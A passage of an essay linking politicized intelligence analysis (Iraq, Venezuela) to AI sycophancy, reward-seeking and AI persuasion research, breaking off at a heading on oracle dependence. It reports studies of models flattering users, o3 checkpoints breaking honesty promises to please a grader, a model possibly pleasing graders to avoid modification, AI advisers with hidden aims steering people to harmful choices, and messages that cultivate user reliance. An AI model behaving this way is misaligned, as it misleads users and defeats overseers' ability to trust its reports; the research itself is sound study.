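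Rovner sees little evidence that such concessions work. The White House increasingly left the agencies out of high-level discussions, and Nixon dismissed Helms in 1972. George Tenet, who ran the CIA before the Iraq war, released intelligence that supported Bush's case even though he knew his analysts had doubts. When no weapons turned up, the White House blamed the agencies' work. These two cases show that softening a judgement doesn't guarantee lasting influence, but we don't know whether Helms or Tenet would have done better by being blunt.

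Analysts sometimes bend their work towards their own preferences. From 1965 to 1970, CIA economists insisted that North Vietnam was not moving weapons through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville, even as signs accumulated that it was. They conceded only when Cambodian officers who had overthrown their government handed over proof. Warner (2019) recounts in *Politicization and Advantage* that a CIA historian interviewed the surviving participants and learned that some had been convinced the American military wanted to extend the war into Cambodia, and were determined not to give it an excuse.

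Pillar thinks this is less common than bending analysis to suit leaders, because analysts take professional pride in being objective. Warner replies that leaders who distort intelligence also take a risk, but do it anyway. Neither has a count, and Warner says nobody knows how common it is.

Betts thinks only some kinds of politicization are harmful. According to Warner, he argues that vital national questions belong in political debate, and that analysts should present their work in a way that addresses leaders' concerns. But policy preferences must never determine the analysts' judgement. This is a reasonable answer to Sherman Kent's worry that intelligence is useless if nobody uses it. A president may well read a paper that opens with this week's negotiation but skip one that opens with a history of the region.

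But packaging can change what the reader believes. Pillar points out that analysts can express the same judgement as "X is true, except for" three things or "X is false, except for" three others, and leave opposite impressions. In 1967 the military command in Vietnam wanted a low figure for enemy strength, and the CIA agreed to an estimate that defined certain militias out of the total and mentioned them only in footnotes and back pages. The CIA's analysts could tell themselves that they had kept their judgement, but most readers saw the smaller number. Betts's line would therefore protect readers better if it covered what they end up believing as well as what the analysts conclude.

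### Did pressure change the estimates on Iraq?

Leaders can ignore unwelcome intelligence, yet some risk a scandal by trying to change it. Rovner, like Robert Jervis, thinks they do this because they have committed themselves to a controversial policy and need the agencies' backing to win over the public, which assumes that the agencies have secret sources. He tested this by comparing pairs of cases, including the American and British governments before the Iraq war, and found that domestic politics explained the pattern better than the personalities or organisations involved.

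The Iraq case is still disputed. The WMD Commission, often called Silberman-Robb, concluded that the agencies had not changed any judgement because of political pressure. It accepted that analysts worked in a climate that did not encourage doubt, but it attributed the failure to bad sources, poor analysis and an assumption nearly everyone shared.

Rovner argues in an essay for FPRI, an American think tank, that the policy came first. In his account, analysts were candid about how little they knew until mid-2002, when the administration began to press for agreement by repeatedly asking the same questions. Their conclusions then became more alarming. No earlier estimate had given Iraq more than 100 tons of chemical agent, and the 2002 Estimate's upper figure of 500 came from the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War, not from new information.

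Prados (2008) makes a similar case in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, using documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. The CIA's public paper of October 2002 was supposed to summarise the classified Estimate, but Prados found a draft of it from July, two months before Congress asked for an Estimate. Much of the argument was the same. The later changes all strengthened the charges against Iraq and closely matched comments from the Pentagon's policy office. Some of the caveats missing from the public paper may therefore never have been in any draft of it.

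The July draft is strong evidence that the administration wanted intelligence for a public campaign, but weaker evidence of what the analysts believed, since an agency can write a one-sided brochure about something it thinks is true. Warner also raises two facts that don't fit well with Rovner's account. The first is that senators asked for the Estimate, which the administration thought unnecessary. The second is that the analysts copied large parts of it from twelve earlier papers because they had only three weeks. Tenet said the Estimate's judgements were consistent with those the agencies had given Bill Clinton's administration.

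The copying doesn't rule out pressure from Bush, because some of those earlier papers may date from the summer of 2002, when Rovner thinks the pressure had already begun. An assessment from December 2000, before Bush took office, is a better comparison. If it was as certain as the 2002 Estimate, pressure from Bush can't explain the certainty. But the government has not fully declassified it, and Tenet is not an ideal witness because he was defending his own record. Rovner says that earlier estimates had not stated definitively that Iraq possessed biological weapons.

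If historians could compare dated drafts with a list of the reports that arrived between them, it would help settle the dispute. Judgements that became firmer without new reports would suggest pressure, as the chemical figure seems to. But after the attacks of September 2001, and after underestimating Iraq's weapons in the 1980s, analysts may have preferred to err on the high side whatever the White House wanted.

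Records of drafts that managers sent back would be better evidence. If managers rejected reassuring drafts more often than alarming ones of similar quality, the innocent explanation would be much weaker. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no sign of a revived weapons programme, yet according to Rovner neither the American nor the British agencies seriously reconsidered their view. Pressure would explain this, but so would stubbornness, since analysts assumed that Iraq was good at hiding things.

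Officials pushed hard for the claim that Iraq and al-Qaida were allied, but the CIA resisted. Pressure apparently failed where analysts had good reason to disagree. On weapons, by contrast, they already suspected that Iraq had some and had little evidence either way. Pillar would expect a leader's wishes to sway their judgment in those conditions. He also thinks the fight over al-Qaida made the agencies less willing to have another.

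Most likely, pressure made an existing belief in Iraqi weapons more certain and helped to remove the doubts. The commission's finding doesn't rule this out. Pillar said in 2006 that any analyst would be reluctant to admit to having written a politicized paper, and that successful politicization is nearly always subtle. An inquiry that asks analysts whether they gave in to pressure will therefore tend to miss it.

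### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

Curlee was working at the White House in January 2025 when the Trump administration asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed the criminal gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. The question closely followed the wording of the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which the administration wanted to use to deport Venezuelans. The council concluded that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was not directing the gang.

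Joe Kent, chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, told the council to revise the paper so that nobody could use it "against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or Trump, according to emails that Just Security describes. The revised version had softer language but the same judgement. Within days of its public release in May 2025, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy.

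This fits Pillar's view that direct pressure often fails to change a conclusion, but the dismissals may have affected papers that nobody had yet written. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, report that fear of retaliation has made some analysts reluctant to contradict the White House. Their sources, two former officials and one serving official, did not say which topics the analysts were avoiding. Five current and former officials said that none of the council's recent assessments had focused on the war in Iran.

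That could be a sign of fear, but the council had also lost staff, and the CIA had stopped helping with the writing during a feud with Gabbard's office. Banco and Landay's updated story adds that the CIA has resumed work on some of the assessments. Gabbard's former office says the number of assessments is close to its historical level. A missing assessment is even harder to interpret than a slanted one, because there is no text to compare with the evidence.

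The administration says it is the one removing politics from intelligence. A spokesperson said that Gabbard was acting "to end the weaponization and politicization" of the agencies. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, reopened the agencies' assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. His review found that the agencies had rushed the work, restricted access to the evidence too tightly, and included a dossier of unverified allegations over senior analysts' objections.

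Curlee accepts that the review found real problems, but notes that a bipartisan Senate inquiry had upheld the original assessment. Betts, in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, thinks the administration's own abuses far outweigh any lapses by analysts. Curlee is an interested party, since the administration dismissed her too, and the faults in the 2016 process deserve the same scrutiny as those of 2002. But those faults show only that the work was careless in places. They don't show that its conclusion was wrong or explain why Gabbard dismissed the people who wrote about Venezuela.

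The administration has also used raw intelligence in public. In July 2026 it released selected reports to support Trump's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election, although the agencies had jointly concluded that China did not try to interfere. According to Curlee, one three-page CIA note in the release had no date, no authoring office and no description of its sources. Without these details, readers could not tell how much weight to give it.

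Warner predicted in 2019 that people would use charges of politicization as a political weapon, especially when the stakes were high and the evidence inconclusive. Betts fears that whichever party is out of power will now assume the agencies' claim to objectivity is false. If so, even honest reports will have less influence.

### Why a sensible boss ends up with yes men

The economist Canice Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) that advice can bend towards the boss's opinion even when the boss is rational and wants the truth. Suppose a manager asks an employee to find something out. She can't see how hard the employee works, and she won't learn the true answer in time to judge the report. But she has a rough opinion of her own, and an employee who has done the work will agree with it more often than one who guesses, so it makes sense for her to reward agreement.

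Suppose the manager wants to know whether a project will work, and the chance is 50% before anyone looks into it. Her hunch about such projects is right 70% of the time. An employee who investigates gets the right answer 80% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. An honest report will match her hunch 62% of the time, because both are right 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7) and both are wrong 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3). An employee who guesses instead of investigating will match it only 50% of the time.

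If the employee doesn't know the manager's hunch, his best chance of matching it is to report honestly. The manager can follow the report and be right 80% of the time. If the employee does know the hunch, repeating it guarantees the reward, so he has no reason to investigate. The manager is then right only 70% of the time, the same as with no adviser.

The manager may also become too sure of herself. When an honest report matches her hunch, the chance that both are right is 0.56 divided by 0.62, or 90%. If the employee is only repeating her view but she thinks the report is honest, she will be 90% sure of things that are true 70% of the time.

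The employee doesn't need to know the manager's hunch for certain. If a rumour about the hunch is right more than 62% of the time, it is a better guide to the hunch than the employee's own findings. In Prendergast's model, the answers are quantities, and the employee adjusts the report part of the way towards what the manager seems to think. The manager can't tell how much of the report comes from the investigation and how much from guessing her opinion.

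She could stop rewarding agreement, but then the employee would have less reason to work. She could keep her opinion to herself, which is hard for a president who has to defend a policy in public. Or she could judge reports by how things turn out, which takes time and works only for questions that eventually get a clear answer.

### AI trained on approval

AI companies face the manager's problem when they train a model on human approval. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they will prefer. The company then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People who can't check an answer will judge it partly by whether it matches what they already think, and users often reveal what they think in their questions.

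Training can make an AI sycophantic, meaning that it tends to say what its user or grader wants to hear. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Shapira and colleagues that reward-based training increases sycophancy when answers that endorse the user's beliefs tend to earn higher rewards.

Even a slight preference for agreement among the people comparing answers can make a model agree much more often. Suppose a model is equally likely to agree or disagree with a user, and people prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. A standard form of the training multiplies the odds of agreement by 55/45 raised to a power that depends on how far the company lets the model move from its starting point. With a power of 10, the odds rise from even to about 7.4 to 1, so the model agrees about 88% of the time.

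Models can also change their answers under very light pressure. Laban and colleagues found that adding "Are you sure?" could make models abandon correct answers, according to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic, and later used a training reward aimed at reducing sycophancy.

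Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested how a user's phrasing affects sycophancy. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They had a model turn each question into ten statements, some bare claims and others beginning with phrases like "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 versions, and two of these models graded the answers from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

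Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Sycophancy also rose with the user's certainty, mostly from a bare claim to "I believe", and only a little more with "I am convinced". It was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

Part of the gap between questions and statements is almost automatic, because a neutral question gives the model no opinion to agree with. The remedies Dubois and colleagues tried are more informative. The table gives their estimates of sycophancy in answers to statements, on the scale of their statistical model, where lower is better.

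| How the AI handled the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Answered it directly | 1.13 |
| Answered after an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Turned it into a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| Answered a question that a separate AI had made from it | −0.55 |

Telling an adviser not to flatter helps somewhat, but hiding the boss's opinion helps more, as the yes-men model would predict. In the most effective version, the AI model that answered never saw what the user thought. But this also hides useful evidence in some cases, such as when a patient is convinced that a drug made them ill last time.

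GPT-4o was much more sycophantic than the two newer models, so developers seem to have made progress. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary acknowledges that the experiments used single messages written by an AI, about questions with no correct answer, so the experiments measured how agreeable the models were, not how often agreeing made them wrong.

Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in real conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Based on Prendergast's model, we would expect the most agreement on subjects like these, where nobody can easily show that an answer was wrong. Another possible cause is that developers may have trained their models more carefully on subjects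 such as medicine.

### Pleasing the grader instead of the user

The grader that rewards a model during training is often not the user, and may be an automatic program. A model could learn to produce what the grader rewards even when users and developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and set out to measure it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team is from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

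Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks the grader's approval and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs under which the two would behave differently. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies wrote code in the style they believed the grader liked, the model was following the grader.

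The researchers didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and change its behaviour. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. In another test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

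| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke promises about as often before reading any documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so its honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, whose training had rewarded cheating. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

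These were coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The versions they tested also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives its released models. But if the same thing happens when people ask for advice, it would be harder to notice than flattery, because users can sometimes tell that a model is echoing their opinion but have no way to recognise the preferences of a grader they don't know.

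### A model has no career to protect

Analysts who soften a report often know what they think but are afraid of what will happen if they write it. A model that agrees with a user has no salary or security clearance to protect, and it may not be holding back a different opinion. Its agreeableness may just be a habit learned from earlier rewards. Job protection could make an analyst more candid right away, but a model will keep agreeing until somebody retrains it or hides the user's opinion from it.

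The difference may shrink as models learn more about their own training. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might try to please graders in order to avoid being modified or to gain influence later. Such a model would be much more like an analyst protecting a career, though their experiments can't distinguish it from one that seeks reward for its own sake.

Professional pride can also protect an analyst's judgement. The acting chair of the National Intelligence Council stood by his conclusion about Venezuela and lost his job. A model might also stick to an answer if its training had rewarded that, but it can't resign in protest or take its concerns to Congress.

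But sycophancy is much easier to prove than politicization. As Pillar points out, nobody can show what an intelligence service would have written under leaders with different wishes. Researchers can, however, ask a model the same question with the user's opinion, with the opposite opinion, and with no opinion at all.

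## How far does AI advice move people?

Researchers can test how far a model adjusts its answers to its user by asking it one question in several versions, but they need experiments on people to measure how far the model's advice moves users. Psychologists already had a method for this, because they had spent decades measuring how people use each other's advice.

### Advice from another person

In a judge-adviser experiment, one person makes an estimate, hears an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. Suppose a woman guesses that two cities are 400 km apart. Her adviser says 600 km, and she changes her answer to 460 km. The weight of advice is the distance she moved, divided by the distance she would have moved if she had copied the adviser:

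weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Her weight is 60 ÷ 200, or 0.3. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely.

The average weight people give to advice in these experiments is usually between about 0.2 and 0.4, so they favour their own view. The usual explanation is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. When both are equally well informed and make independent errors, the best weight is 0.5, because averaging the two estimates cancels some of the errors.

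Discounting advice does little harm when the adviser is about as accurate as the person being advised. If the woman and her adviser are each typically 20 km out, averaging their estimates reduces her error to about 14 km, and giving the adviser's estimate a weight of 0.3 reduces it to about 15 km. But if the adviser is typically only 5 km out, copying the adviser would leave her 5 km out, while a weight of 0.3 would leave her 14 km out. Discounting protects her from a bad adviser, but it also loses her most of the benefit of a very good one. We therefore can't treat a high weight as a sign of manipulation, or a low one as a sign of good judgement, without knowing how good the advice was.

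### When the adviser agrees

The formula is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because it then divides zero by zero. Such advice can still make people more confident in what they already thought.

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people short descriptions of patients' symptoms. Participants chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard a recommendation in a synthetic voice and then chose again. The researchers scripted the advice to agree with each participant half the time, whatever they had picked.

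When the advice contradicted them, participants changed their diagnosis 46% of the time. Advice that agreed with them raised their confidence by 0.96 points on average, while contradictory advice lowered it by only 0.09. That smaller change is an average across people who kept their diagnosis, whose confidence fell by 0.36 points, and people who switched, who were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

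Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the lopsided result as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits existing beliefs. But a rational person could show the same pattern. Suppose a user is 60% sure of one diagnosis and gives each of two others 20%. The AI is right 70% of the time, and its errors are split equally between the two wrong answers. If it agrees with her, Bayes' rule takes her to 88%. If it names another diagnosis, she should switch and be 54% sure of the new one. Her confidence in her chosen diagnosis rises by 28 points in the first case and falls by 6 in the second, although she applied the same rule to both pieces of advice.

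An AI's agreement is risky when both it and the user are wrong. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI repeated pathologists' mistaken estimates of how much of a sample was tumour, which reinforced the mistakes. A sycophantic model would often do this, making its users overconfident.

The effect may not extend to subjects on which people already have firm views. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, some participants talked to an AI that tried to strengthen their political opinions, and others to one that tried to weaken them. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they could raise it. Perhaps people who had held an opinion for years had little confidence left to gain, unlike someone guessing at a stranger's illness.

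### AI against expert persuaders

The largest effects come from experiments in which researchers told an AI to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

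The AI models moved people by about 13 points. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and the debaters had also chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Persuaders | Average shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
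| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Much of the AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. With these limits, it also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

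Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were free to reject what they were told, but they were very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up.

A further experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

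These effects had largely faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new £1 donation. This is a serious limitation for a political campaign, but it matters much less for the tenant with the eviction notice, who will have acted before the effect wears off.

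### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in these experiments had agreed to a long conversation on a subject the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

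Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument.

That conclusion is convincing for politics, but it doesn't show that covert influence is weak, because the two groups differed in how much argument they saw as well as how openly it was made. Someone who rarely mentions economic policy to a chatbot gives it few chances to slip in an argument. But when people ask for advice, they raise the subject themselves and want an answer. A model with a slant on tenancy law would have a tenant's full attention whenever she asked about her eviction.

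In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly that the results of persuasion studies have not carried over to the real world. The covert experiment supports this, but a lack of visible cases is weak evidence by itself, because nobody can observe what voters would have thought without their chatbots.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

In two other experiments, people sought help with a decision from an AI that had a secret goal. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with friends. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants chose an option, discussed the decision with an AI and then chose again.

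In purchasing decisions, people who talked to an AI with a hidden aim moved to a harmful option in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for those who talked to a neutral AI. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%.) In decisions about emotional problems, the figures were 42% and 13%. A third AI, which had both a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics, was no more effective than the one with only a hidden aim.

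Most participants didn't seem to notice the AI's hidden aim. About 87% described that AI as helpful, and only 13% of those discussing purchases volunteered that it might have had a motive of its own. The neutral AI wasn't much of a safeguard in the purchases either, moving people to the good option in 32% of cases and to a harmful one in 28%. But the choices were imaginary, and people spending their own money might have resisted more.

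Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind included small real stakes in their nine studies of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed public policy, finance or health with one of two versions of Gemini 3 Pro, which had the same kind of covert goal. One version was told to use manipulative tactics, and the other was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A comparison group read information cards that were equally slanted towards one choice. Afterwards, participants could commit in principle to acting on their view, and could also commit money.

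The comparison group's cards were slanted too, so any difference shows what a conversation adds to one-sided information. The total influence of a slanted adviser could be larger. Akbulut and colleagues found that the model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but that results varied between countries and subjects. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the model was least effective on health, where the task concerned dietary supplements, and that success on one subject did not predict success on another.

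How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how much it influenced people. Sabour and colleagues similarly found that giving a model a list of tactics made no difference. A slanted model that uses no manipulative tactics may therefore be just as effective as one that does. Counting tactics in transcripts helps developers see how a model tries to influence people, but it doesn't measure how much the model succeeds.

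### When the AI had no side to take

Most people who ask a model for advice are talking to one that has not been instructed to persuade them. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. One group discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another discussed it with a fellow participant, and a third decided alone. The researchers told the advisers only what the decision was.

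Participants rated the AI as more rational and more trustworthy than the human advisers and found its advice more convincing, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. The AI wrote eight times as many words and gave reasons far more often. Yet the average donation was £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

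The advice may have had an effect despite the null result. Based on the published figures, people who got AI advice could plausibly have given, on average, anything from about £10 less to £1 more than people who got none, and £10 would be a third of the average gift. Maier and colleagues describe the evidence for no difference as weak to moderate.

The transcripts may explain why the two kinds of advice had similar results. Advisers who named a sum suggested almost the same one, £36.70 on average from the AI and £35.90 from people. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, users seem to have influenced the model rather than the other way around. It lowered its suggestions to about what they had in mind and affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

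### Why the results differ

The two experiments on charity are worth comparing because both involved real money and a recent model. The AI that tried to raise money for Save the Children had three times the effect of the canvassers, while the AI that only discussed a donation had no effect that Maier and colleagues could detect. The obvious explanation is that only the first AI was instructed to persuade.

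But an AI doesn't need such instructions to change people's minds. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had 2,193 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. The AI reduced belief about as well when the researchers told it to inform people as when they told it to persuade them. It did much worse only when they told it to persuade without using evidence or arguments. The effect probably depends on whether the model gives evidence that points one way. The model in the lottery experiment mostly gave people reasons for what they already wanted to do.

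AI can also persuade people with false evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues allowed models to lie and told them to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing against the conspiracy was not consistently more effective. Telling the models to provide only accurate information made them far worse at promoting conspiracies. This is somewhat encouraging for oracle AI, but the instruction works best where the false side has few true facts to select from, and a slanted adviser on an ordinary policy question would have many.

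What people believe about their adviser also affects how much its advice moves them. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino and colleagues (2026) had an AI write all the replies in conversations about matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but told some participants they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. People tended to think an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

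Warning people that a chatbot intends to persuade them can reduce its influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), such a warning did so on all 60 British policy issues studied, by an estimated two points or more on each. But a similar warning made no clear difference to the conversations about conspiracy theories. This might be because, when the facts against a conspiracy theory are overwhelming, knowing that someone wants to convince you of them is no reason to reject them.

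Researchers also get different answers depending on what they measure. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated, and in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. People's opinions of an adviser are an even worse guide to how much it influences them. The lottery players found the AI far more convincing than the human advisers but did not give more as a result. In the Amazon experiment, many of the shoppers rated the customer reviews as more helpful than the AI summary, even though the summary had influenced them more.

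Finally, people move less when they already care about the answer and have made up their minds. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment before the 2024 American election in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is less than a third of the 13-point shift on British policy issues, though the American conversations were also shorter and used older models. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

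High stakes could make people more or less resistant to AI advice. Someone worried about their own symptoms might cling to the diagnosis they hope for, or trust their sense of their own body over a chatbot's opinion. They might also be frightened enough to accept the first confident answer. Experiments with imaginary patients and £1 bonuses can't show which reaction is more common.

### What if the adviser knows far more than the reader?

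The AI models in these experiments already had more information about British policy or malaria charities than most participants did. But participants could judge the advice partly by their own values, and researchers could check the facts afterwards. A far more capable AI might give advice that neither group could judge.

Extrapolating from today's models to that situation is hard. The AI lost its lead over the debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, so its advantage probably didn't come from a deeper understanding of each person. A more capable model might acquire that understanding and find the one short argument that would sway a particular reader. It might also be barely more persuasive, because a reader can take in only so much and some opinions may not change whatever anyone says. Better results from newer models on the same test would favour the first possibility,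 but only for questions like the ones tested.

A more basic difficulty is that the researchers in the manipulation experiments had to know in advance which options were harmful. If an adviser understood a decision much better than the researchers did, they could still measure how far its advice moved people, but not whether it moved them in the right direction. Someone with a weight of advice of 0.95 might be sensibly following an excellent adviser or being misled by a dishonest one.

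Researchers can imitate part of the gap by choosing questions that they can answer and participants can't. This would show what happens when people can't work out the answer themselves, but someone in the laboratory would still know it. Researchers also can't ethically let an AI seriously harm participants, so Akbulut and colleagues used minor losses as an indicator of larger ones.

### One adviser with millions of readers

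A trivial effect on each person can be large across a population. If ten million people used a model that moved opinion by 1 percentage point, as the covert chatbot did, 100,000 of them would change sides.

Human advisers are biased too, but their biases can partly cancel out. Suppose 10,000 financial advisers have 1,000 clients each, and each adviser shifts their clients' choices by 5 percentage points, towards or away from a certain product at random. Across all ten million clients, the typical net shift is only 0.05 points, or 5,000 people. A single AI model advising the same clients with a 1-point slant has a fifth of the influence on each client, but its net shift is 100,000 people, twenty times as large. The real difference is probably smaller, because human advisers often share a slant, for instance when they all earn commission on the same product.

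People also use several different models, and these are not equally persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. Overall, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Competition between models would dilute a slant found in only one company's models, but not a slant that all the companies' models had picked up from similar training.

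Small slants are difficult to detect in experiments on people. A simple comparison needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-percentage-point difference in answers to an evenly split yes-or-no question. None of the experiments described here was nearly that large. Measuring each person's opinion beforehand reduces the number needed, but an experiment can still easily miss an effect that would matter across a country.

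Questioning the model directly thousands of times costs much less, but its answers can differ from the advice it gives users. In the lottery experiment, anyone who had asked the model directly would have expected it to push users towards giving away the whole prize, but in conversation it suggested giving away little more than a third. To measure the slant that users encounter, researchers would need to study real conversations or very good imitations of them.

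Even a huge experiment of the usual kind would miss effects that arise only when many people follow the same advice. Suppose a model suggests that drivers avoid a traffic jam by taking a back road. A few hundred randomly chosen drivers who get this advice will get home sooner than the others, but if every driver in the city gets it, the back road will jam too.

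## Does reliance on an adviser grow with use?

Most experiments on AI advice last a single conversation, but people often use the same model for months. If each good answer makes them a little less likely to check the next one, a model with little influence over a new user could eventually determine much of what that user does.

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), Adam Oberman, a mathematician at McGill University, models this worry mathematically to work out which safeguards would still protect someone after long use of an oracle. His main departure from earlier work on confining an oracle is to treat reliance as something the oracle's messages can change.

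### A rule for how reliance changes

Oberman's example is a driver who asks an AI assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking. A year later, the driver follows the route turn by turn and couldn't work it out alone.

In the model, reliance is the probability that the driver does what the assistant says. The rest of the time, the driver does what they would have done anyway. After each round of advice, reliance changes by this rule:

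next reliance = (1 − decay) × reliance + cultivation × (1 − reliance)

Decay is the share of reliance that fades each round, as when a driver gets back into the habit of planning routes. Cultivation is how strongly a message builds reliance. A bare list of turns might build none, while a message congratulating the driver on trusting the route might build some. Cultivation applies only to the choices the driver still makes alone, so reliance grows more slowly the higher it already is.

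Suppose the driver follows the assistant 20% of the time, decay is 5% and cultivation is 10%. The driver keeps 19 of the 20 points and gains a tenth of the remaining 80, so reliance rises to 27%. If the assistant keeps sending such messages, reliance levels off at 67%, where each round's gain equals the loss. If it stops, reliance fades towards zero.

An assistant's message can make a driver more dependent on it without changing what the driver does that day. The assistant can recommend the route the driver would have chosen anyway, but word the message so that the driver is less likely to check tomorrow's recommendation. An inspector who compared the recommended route with the driver's usual one would find no difference.

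### Why an oracle might build dependence

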